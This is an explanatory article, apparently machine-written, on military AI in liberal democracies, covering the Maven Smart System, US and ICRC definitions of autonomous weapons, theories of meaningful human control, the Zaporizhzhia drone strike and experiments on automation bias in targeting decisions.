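# Military AI in liberal democracies: human control, proportionality and accountability in targeting, electronic warfare and air command

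## How armed forces use AI on live data

Military AI ranges from payroll forecasts to weapons, but the hardest questions of law and control come from software that turns live data from satellites, drones, radars and radio receivers into a list of targets, a jamming signal or an instruction to an aircraft, within minutes or less. Most of this software uses machine learning. Engineers adjust a statistical model until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, rather than writing rules for recognising, say, a tank. In the field, the model processes unlabelled data from places and weather that the examples may not have included. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and had to work with its developers to improve it.

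Armed forces want such software mainly because they collect far more than they can look at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The footage that analysts did watch was stored in separate systems with incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's main targeting-AI project, estimates that staff once spent 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it.

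### One vehicle through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps armies follow to find a possible target, identify it, approve it, strike it and assess the result. They used this cycle long before AI. A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows where they now use software.

Suppose a truck is parked under trees beside a farm road. A radar satellite passes over and records a large metal object. A drone films the truck from the side. Ground receivers pick up a short radio burst and can place its source only within a patch 400 metres across. The software first has to work out which of these reports concern the same object, a step called fusion. It compares positions, times and margins of error, finds that the drone's fix lies inside the radio patch and 15 metres from the satellite's, and joins all three reports into one track. If the burst actually came from a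 car in the next lane, the track will wrongly show the truck as carrying a military radio.

Next, a computer-vision model processes the drone's video and outputs a number for each type of object it has learned: rocket launcher 0.87, crane truck 0.09, anything else 0.04. The highest number is the confidence score. It can be read as an 87 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 87 of every 100 objects with this score turned out to be launchers in tests, and if those tests resembled this farm road. According to CSIS, the system that US forces use draws a yellow box around the object on the screen, and an analyst can confirm or reject the label.

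The software then adds the truck to a list of possible targets, ordered by priorities that the command has set, and proposes ways to hit it. A rocket battery could fire in three minutes, while an aircraft with a smaller guided bomb is nine minutes away. The user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Here the rocket battery is quicker but more likely to damage the farmhouse, which a ranking by speed alone would not show.

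A person then decides whether to strike. In British practice, according to an article in the online defence policy magazine War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. If the commander approves, the coordinates go to the firing unit, the drone films the result, and an analyst records the damage in the same system.

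A decision-support system does all of this except the deciding. It analyses data and recommends targets, weapons or plans to a person who takes the formal decision. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The distinction is less clear in practice than on paper, because the commander chooses only among what has come through fusion, classification and ranking. The War on the Rocks article calls this problem the "triage trap". If the model had scored the truck as a crane, the truck might never have reached the commander's list.

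### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the usual example of targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a US data-integration company, replaced it and has been the main contractor since. The wider programme is still called Maven and also produces the recognition models, whose detections appear on the Smart System platform.

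Much of its development took place in the 18th Airborne Corps during exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in a headquarters basement, according to the U.S. Department of War. Probasco writes that at least 21 companies worked with the soldiers in 90-day rounds of building, testing and feedback, and that each round was tied to an exercise that ran from simulation to live fire at practice targets. She classifies the result as a decision-support system.

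In 2024 the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, according to CSIS, citing the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. The system shows detections on a shared map, moves a chosen one into a workflow, proposes and ranks the aircraft or batteries that could strike it, passes on the order, and stores the damage assessment. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this sequence in public in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes him describing how to turn an object into a detection: "left click, right click, left click". A former senior defence official complained to the same outlet that viewers would conclude, wrongly in the official's view, that AI was running the war.

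Large language models were added later. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic, to classified networks, and Claude has since powered the system's language functions. Analysts can ask questions in plain English, request possible courses of action, or search thousands of detections for a pattern over time. An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's vision models, told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

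The best-known of these claims is Probasco's, that in the exercises a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. This compares an exercise with a war, and it rests largely on observation of an exercise and interviews with people who built or used the system. Like the fivefold and tenfold figures, it concerns speed and staffing, not how often the targets were the right ones.

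Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command (the eleven headquarters that run American operations by region or function) was using Maven by March 2026. A memo of 9 March ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, a formal budget line with stable funding, by the end of September. CSIS infers that Maven has roughly 80,000 users from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's own claim that the user base doubles every six months. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the Pentagon is extending the platform to logistics, force readiness and budgeting, and commanders who once waited hours for satellite images now get them in minutes with the detections already marked. US forces used Maven heavily in the 2026 war with Iran.

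NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) made the purchase together with Palantir. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the system's uses include targeting, and the process took only six months from requirement to purchase. The system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, with clearance for classified networks, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It runs models from the French company Mistral and from Meta. The task-force director said that NATO deployed more than 50 applications on the system during 2025 and that the alliance's data stay on its own servers, as reported in Rozouvan's *Maven Smart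 System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026).

NATO members' national forces do not have to use a system that NATO buys. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces, as TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports, and the head of Germany's cyber command ruled it out in April 2026 because he found it unthinkable that a private firm's staff should have access to a national military database. CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* adds that France wants to field its own platform, Arcadia, by mid-2027, and that the Netherlands, which uses some Palantir software, wants a European replacement within two years. Ukraine, however, has used Maven widely against Russia.

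### Jamming and air combat leave less time

A person who approves a target in this kind of system usually has minutes to decide, but a fast pace of strikes can shorten that time. War on the Rocks divides a day by a thousand strikes, the tempo widely cited for the war with Iran, and gets about 86 seconds per decision. That average assumes targets are handled one at a time. Real headquarters work on many targets in parallel and can prepare some of them days ahead, so it doesn't show how long any one officer looked. Still, Probasco reports that army leaders hope for a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, which would leave 3.6 seconds for each if they were made one at a time.

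Electronic warfare is the military use of the electromagnetic spectrum to detect, deceive or disrupt an opponent and to protect one's own forces. Its data are radio signals rather than images. A receiver measures each signal's frequency, the length and spacing of its pulses, and the direction it came from. Software sorts the pulses by emitter, meaning any source of radio or radar signals, military or civilian. It then compares each emitter with a library of known types and picks a response. In newer systems, learned models help when nothing in the library fits. A modern radar can change frequency from one pulse to the next, less than a thousandth of a second apart, which is too fast for a person to approve each response. People instead decide beforehand which frequencies, areas and emitters the system may jam, and they can switch it off. Automated air defence has long worked in a similar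 way. It can complete an engagement without a person, but only within narrow limits that people have set in advance.

Combat-air command involves decisions on timescales from hours to fractions of a second. In an operations centre, planning software uses target lists, weather, fuel, threat reports and the state of each squadron to propose which aircraft should go where. Planners have hours to accept or change the plan, or minutes if a new target appears while the aircraft are flying. An uncrewed combat aircraft flies partly under the control of its own software, which uses data from its radar, infrared and navigation sensors and from links with other aircraft. The software adjusts steering and spacing many times a second, whether or not an AI pilot is choosing the manoeuvres. A human pilot in a nearby jet, or a controller on the ground, sets the tasks and may have only seconds to permit or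 refuse an attack.

### The rules that apply to an attack

The same body of law governs a strike whether a person or an AI model found the target. Its main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The rule of distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions (Article 57) requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

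Distinction, proportionality and precautions all apply to the truck by the farm road. If it is a crane in a farmer's yard, distinction forbids the strike, whatever the confidence score. If it is a launcher, proportionality still requires someone to weigh the advantage of destroying it against the likely harm to the people in the farmhouse. And if the drone could circle once more, or the crew could wait for the smaller bomb, without losing the target, the duty to take precautions may require the delay.

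More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and India, all democracies with large militaries, are not. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel and India have neither signed nor ratified it. All three are still bound by the 1949 conventions, which they have ratified, and by customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as obligatory. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that distinction, proportionality and precautions are customary rules both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. The US military's manual on the law of war treats distinction and proportionality as binding, and Israel's Supreme Court applied both as custom in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. The disagreements concern details, such as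 how much doubt about a target an attacker may accept. These details matter in an alliance because officers from states inside and outside the treaty may work on the same target list.

### Which states count as liberal democracies

A liberal democracy is a state in which elected civilians control the armed forces, independent courts can rule against the government, and a free press can publish what the forces want to keep secret. Each gives people outside the chain of command some way to find out what targeting software did and to object to it. The democracies whose use of military AI is best documented, or whose rules other states most often compare, are the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia, Israel and Ukraine.

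Democracy indexes do not all put these countries in the same class. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates political systems every year, moved Israel from liberal to electoral democracy in its 2024 report, largely because of the government's attacks on the judiciary. Freedom House, a US organisation that uses a broader scale of political rights and civil liberties, still rated Israel "Free" in 2025, but rated Ukraine only "Partly Free". Ukraine has been under martial law since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and its constitution and laws bar national elections while martial law lasts. The Economist Intelligence Unit downgraded the United States to a "flawed democracy" in its index for 2016 and has kept it there since.

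## What human control means and where the decision is made

Armed forces usually answer concerns about AI targeting by saying that a person makes the decision. The Indian news magazine Outlook India, for example, reports that Israel's military describes a process in which analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and a commander makes the final decision. This can be true and still leave open how much the officers knew and whether they could realistically have refused. Official definitions are of limited use here because they classify weapons by the narrower question of whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

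### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons

The best-known definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 directive with the same number, and the White House has since ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum, to update the 2023 version within 90 days.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may also find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and steer a missile onto the target. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is operator-supervised if its design lets the operator end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The directive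 still classes a supervised weapon as autonomous, since it needs no human input after activation, although many writers treat supervision as a middle level and speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

In the earlier example of the truck by the farm road, if an officer clicks on the truck and a missile homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the officer instead sends a drone along the road to find and hit any rocket launcher, the drone is autonomous. If the officer can also watch the drone's video and call off the attack, the drone is operator-supervised.

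The boundary is less clear for "specific target groups". The directive gives the examples of a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and excludes a general class, such as every tank of one model. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the US law and policy journal Just Security, describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether drones that then search for individual tanks are still engaging the group the operator selected.

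A weapon's category depends on how a force intends to use it as well as on what it can do. Altius drones from the US company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. A force that uses them this way has a semi-autonomous weapon, but it could change that with a new order or a software setting. Outside observers often can't tell whether an operator or the weapon chose a target. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had selected the targets, which the manufacturer disputes.

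The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition but puts more emphasis on what the user doesn't know. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, after activation, sensor readings trigger the strike when they match a general description of a target. An earlier ICRC position calls this description a "target profile". The user therefore cannot determine in advance "who or what will be struck" (ICRC, 2026), or exactly when or where.

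Neither definition mentions AI. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets both. Even a mine that explodes under the weight of a vehicle comes close to meeting the ICRC's definition, whereas the directive excludes mines. States have not settled the matter by treaty, and a UN review conference in November 2026 ended without a clear mandate to negotiate one, according to ICRC (2026).

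### What the US directive requires and what it excludes

Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve most of them twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined first by the under secretary for research and then by the under secretary for acquisition. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request input. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

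Four uses need no senior review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, which could include some jamming.

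These weapons must still meet the directive's general standards, including realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Their interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give clear feedback and provide a clear way to switch functions on and off.

The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Some of these exclusions are easy to defend. For example, an unguided shell does not select targets. The exclusion of systems that are not weapons matters far more for software such as Maven.

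The directive uses the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel they need to be self-sufficient. On the more natural reading, software that recommends targets is not part of a weapon system, although one could argue that it is related equipment. A rocket battery can fire at coordinates from a radio call or a paper map, so it doesn't need the software to be self-sufficient, and one targeting platform may serve dozens of different weapons.

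The directive lists pointing out and ranking possible targets among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. A ranking program built into a missile launcher has to meet the directive's standards for testing and interfaces, but the same program probably doesn't have to if it runs on a headquarters server and sends its results to that launcher.

Whether Maven counts as a weapon matters because the directive contains specific duties to test a system under realistic conditions and to keep monitoring it for changes in its surroundings. These duties suit a model that gets worse when the weather changes. Even as a weapon, Maven would be exempt from senior review, because a person selects the targets, which makes it semi-autonomous. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI also apply beyond weapons, and the law on attacks applies whatever tools the attacker used, but the principles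 are more general than the directive's duties. Just Security adds that in future the autonomy may sit mainly in the network that connects weapons, which would make any policy written around the single weapon system harder to apply.

### Three phrases for human control

Definitions of autonomy specify who selects the target. Governments and campaigners have used several other phrases to describe how much influence a person should have.

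The British organisation Article 36, which campaigns on the humanitarian effects of weapons, brought the term *meaningful human control* into circulation in 2013. It called for such control over individual attacks, not only over the general decision to use a weapon. In a 2016 briefing paper for the organisation, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's indication, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They asked for predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable. The phrase was meant to start a negotiation, and it leaves open how predictable the technology has to be and whether "an individual attack" means one missile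 or an afternoon's operation against a convoy.

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that they control the weapon continuously. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the setting. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, the United States argued for "judgment" over "control" on the grounds that an operator may control every function of a weapon manually and still exercise hardly any judgment, if they press a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike. This is a good point, and very close to the one Roff and Moyes had made in defence of the rival phrase, "meaningful human control". The weakness of the US wording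 is the word "appropriate", because the directive sets no minimum and the department that wants the weapon also decides what level of judgment is appropriate for it.

*Context-appropriate human involvement* comes from the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which requires it for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under this policy, involvement can mean supervising the system in real time or controlling it beforehand by setting the limits within which it operates. The British wording is more explicit than the American about control in advance, but "involvement" is a weaker word than "control" or "judgment", because a person can be involved in a decision without having much effect on it.

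People who use these phrases disagree about whether control in advance is enough. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a website for military professionals, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control while the weapon is in use, and that forces may have to design and use such systems at human speed. British policy allows earlier input to replace control during use. The more plausible view seems to depend on the surroundings. A rule such as "engage anything small that flies low and fast towards this ship" will rarely pick out a civilian object on the open sea, but on a city street almost any rule that a programmer can write in advance will sometimes do so.

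### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the idea more precisely. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. The paper extended this theory from a person's mind to a whole system of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

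They call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. Suppose the commander wants to spare the farmhouse beside the truck. If the software ranks weapons by speed alone, the family's presence makes no difference to its output, and the tracking condition fails at that step. The commander may still notice the house and choose the smaller bomb, in which case the system as a whole does respond, but it depends entirely on the commander to do so.

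Tracing requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In practice, this understanding is often split between people. If an engineer knows that the model confuses crane trucks with launchers but has never heard of this farm, and a captain knows the farm but not the model's weakness, nobody meets the condition.

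Under this theory, having a human operator is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A weapon without an operator could in principle satisfy both conditions, and one whose operator approves everything could fail both. Critics of autonomous weapons may find this too permissive. The theory also leaves open whose reasons count when the commander, the legal adviser and the manufacturer want different things, and how closely the system must respond to those reasons.

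Still, tracking suggests an experiment in which testers change a fact that ought to matter, for example by painting a red cross on the truck or parking a school bus next to it, and check whether the system changes its recommendation or at least alerts someone to the fact. If it does neither, human control with respect to that fact depends entirely on whoever looks at the picture.

### Four practical tests

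The phrases and the theory share enough to yield four tests that an outsider can apply to a particular system in a particular setting.

Human control requires the person to know what the target is supposed to be, what evidence supports that identification, who else is nearby, and under what conditions the system tends to be wrong. Both tracing and the legal duty to verify targets require this knowledge.

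Human control requires that the person has enough time to check each recommendation properly. If an officer receives 20 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, the officer can check only 12 of them. The other eight must either wait or be approved without a proper check. A headquarters that doesn't allow them to wait has therefore decided that 40 per cent of its recommendations will go unchecked.

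Human control requires that the person be able to stop a strike by refusing it, without special permission or fear of punishment. Without this power, the person's reasons make no difference to the outcome, so the tracking condition is not met.

The **power to stop** an attack means that someone can call it off after approval if the facts change. Many ordinary weapons do not allow this. An artillery shell, for example, cannot be recalled, but it reaches its target within a minute or two, while some drones fly or search for hours. The power to stop therefore matters more when more time passes between the last human choice and the impact.

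Strength on one test can partly make up for weakness on another. A crew that cannot recall its weapon can compensate by knowing more before launch, or by limiting where and for how long the weapon operates. In a 2020 report, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute similarly argued that armed forces need a combination of controls, which they grouped into limits on the weapon and its targets, limits on the environment, and human supervision.

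### Does the person who approves a strike decide it?

The official assurance about decision-support systems relies on an argument that officials seldom spell out. It can be put as follows:

1. The strike does not happen unless the person approves it.
2. The person could have refused.
3. The person knows what they are approving.
4. Anyone who knowingly approves an act that they could have prevented has decided on that act.
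5. So the person who approves a strike has decided it.

Some systems act only if a person approves, while others treat silence as approval and go ahead unless somebody objects. Even where approval is necessary, so are many other things. The strike on the truck also would not have happened if the fusion software had kept the radio burst separate, or if the model had scored the truck as a crane. Only the person's contribution seems to be a choice, which explains why nobody should blame the software, but this does not show that the choice determined very much.

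Whether the officer could have refused depends on the circumstances. Every approval screen has some way to decline, but an officer may have only seconds to use it, or may have to justify each refusal in writing when approvals need no explanation. Soldiers have always made choices under pressure, but the same pressure harms a decision more when the person making it has less information. An officer with a few seconds and a label on a screen has less information than an anti-aircraft gunner in 1944, who also had only seconds but was looking at the aircraft.

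The premise about knowledge is the most doubtful. In the worked example, the officer believes that they are approving a strike on a rocket launcher that has just sent a military radio signal. If the signal came from a car in the next lane and the truck is a crane, the officer did not knowingly approve the strike that takes place. Commanders have always relied on reports that they could not check for themselves, but they can ask a scout how far away he stood and whether he is sure. They cannot question a confidence score in this way, although unlike a scout's word it can come with test results from thousands of similar cases. If the commander has those results and the tests resembled the present scene, the model may even be more reliable than the scout. Without those results, the commander has little basis for judging how far to trust the score.

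The remaining general principle, that knowing approval amounts to a decision, conflates whether to strike a target with which targets come up for approval. If the command displays only detections with a score above 0.80, the truck, at 0.87, appears on the list. With a threshold of 0.90 it would not, and the people in the farmhouse would have been safe without anyone deciding to spare them. Whoever set the threshold made part of the decision, as did whoever told the software to rank weapons by speed. The law already allows for this, since Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack.

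The argument establishes that the approving officer has formally made a decision and owes the legal duties that come with it. It establishes control only when its premises about refusal and knowledge are true in the particular case, and a rule that a human must approve every strike cannot make them true.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August, after investigating the strike, that the drone had selected its own final target. Meduza, an independent Russian news site, summarises the evidence in *NYT* (2026). Operators apparently programmed the drone, a cheap model called Molniya, to fly to the station. As it approached, its software is thought to have picked out an object it had been trained to recognise,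 probably the propane tanks.

Ukrainian investigators found cameras but no antennas in the wreckage, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody could steer the drone or call it back. It does not show that the software selected a target, because a cruise missile can also fly to a fixed point without a radio link. The evidence for target selection comes from a small Nvidia computer whose contents the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian experts said it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

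These experts and officials all belong to one side in the war. The reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. The account is plausible and fairly detailed, but no neutral laboratory is known to have checked the code.

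Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that the experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls them the first documented civilian deaths from such a system. A day after the investigation appeared, The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* cited experts who knew of no confirmed case of fully autonomous weapons directly targeting people. These statements are compatible because the drone's presumed target was a tank of gas near the people, not the people themselves.

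Whether the weapon was autonomous depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, an operator selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, which would fit the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the target was the tank, the software selected it from a general class, and the weapon was autonomous. It would help to know what the drone would do at a station without tanks. If it would fly on to look for tanks elsewhere, it would clearly be selecting targets. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon fits more easily, because the operators could not determine exactly what the drone would strike.

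The deaths also resulted from people choosing to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and an ordinary guided weapon aimed at the same tanks could have killed the same three people. But the software adds a different kind of error, because a drone that misrecognises an object can fly accurately into the wrong one, whereas a shell that misses lands near the point its crew chose. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country is also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests.

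### The tests applied

The table applies the four tests to the Zaporizhzhia drone and to three more common systems. The entries for the drone depend on the published account being correct.

| Case | Under Directive 3000.09 | Knowledge | Time | Power to refuse | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked target list | Probably excluded: not a weapon system | Label, score and image, but not what the model missed | From seconds to days | Yes on paper; in practice depends on workload and orders | Until launch; afterwards depends on the munition |
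| Ship's air-defence gun on automatic | Operator-supervised; exempt from senior review | The type of threat, not each object | Ample before activation, seconds per engagement | By leaving automatic mode off | Yes, but often too late for the first burst |
| Unarmed jammer | Excluded if the platform is unarmed | Permitted frequencies and areas, not each signal | Ample beforehand, none per pulse | When setting the limits | Yes, by switching off |
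| Zaporizhzhia drone | Not a US system; category disputed | The place and type of object, not who was there | Before launch only | Before launch only | None |

A ship's automatic anti-missile gun shows how control in advance can work and how it can fail. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second crosses the last two kilometres to a ship in less than seven seconds, so a crew that had to approve each burst would often be too late. Instead, the crew decides when to switch on automatic mode, which they can do when they know no friendly or civilian aircraft are close. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the automatic gun on the American frigate *Jarrett* locked onto a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an incoming missile. The gun fired according to its rule, in a situation the crew had not foreseen, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

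The jammer is easy to stop, because its signal ends when someone switches it off. But switching it off does not help an ambulance crew whose call failed to get through while it was on.

The ranked list is the only one of the four in which a person looks at each target before anyone fires, but its entries are the least certain because they depend more on staffing, orders and tempo than on the design of the software. A headquarters that halves its staff and doubles the length of its list considerably reduces human control, even if the software and the approving officer stay the same.

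## Whether a person checking AI recommendations is in control

An officer who works through a ranked list of targets can, at least formally, refuse any entry. Researchers can test in experiments whether people in this position actually refuse the wrong ones, by deliberately giving them wrong advice and counting how many follow it. The best-documented real case is the war in Gaza.

### When relying on a machine is a mistake

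Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines it as relying on an AI aid more than its reliability justifies.

Agreeing with a machine is not in itself a sign of automation bias. Suppose a model labels 95 of every 100 vehicles correctly, and an analyst who sees the same pictures labels 80 correctly. If the analyst overrules the model whenever they disagree, only 80 labels will be correct, so accepting every label would be better. This holds only if the model is equally accurate on the vehicles now in view and the analyst has no relevant information that the model lacks. If the model labels a truck under the trees a launcher, but a farmer has just told the analyst's unit that it is his crane, the analyst should overrule the model. An analyst who has read the farmer's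 message and still approves the strike because of the label is showing automation bias.

That would be an error of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine gave no alert. For example, the software might fail to mark a school beside the target, and the officer might not look for one.

People also reject machine outputs that are correct, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The US Navy's inquiry found, more narrowly, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported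 that it was descending. In 2003, by contrast, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame these partly on faults in automated tracking and identification, and partly on an established habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Telling crews to trust machines less might have helped prevent the Patriot accidents, but not the shooting down of the airliner.

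### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's, practised five times, and then identified ten partly or heavily obscured aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

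Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a middling background, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But this rate counts every change, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. The fall to 16 per cent could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice, or that they ignored good advice. Most participants also had little reason to insist on their own answers. Even in the practice rounds, with a clear view and no time limit, they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five.

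Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online to play a drone operator. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

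When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for first answers to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. A human-like appearance made little difference, since people reversed in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that only displayed text.

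The participants clearly trusted the robot more than its performance justified, though their choice looks less foolish given what they knew. They saw the image for less than a second and never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It can be reasonable to defer to an adviser you believe is better, but they believed this without any evidence. A headquarters that receives new software without test results could easily make the same mistake.

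Neither experiment focused on soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, so cadets still switched about half as often as civilians.

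Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful. They say they kept only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are about as many as the design should produce for all easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the 516 trials do include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having "rejected" correct advice.

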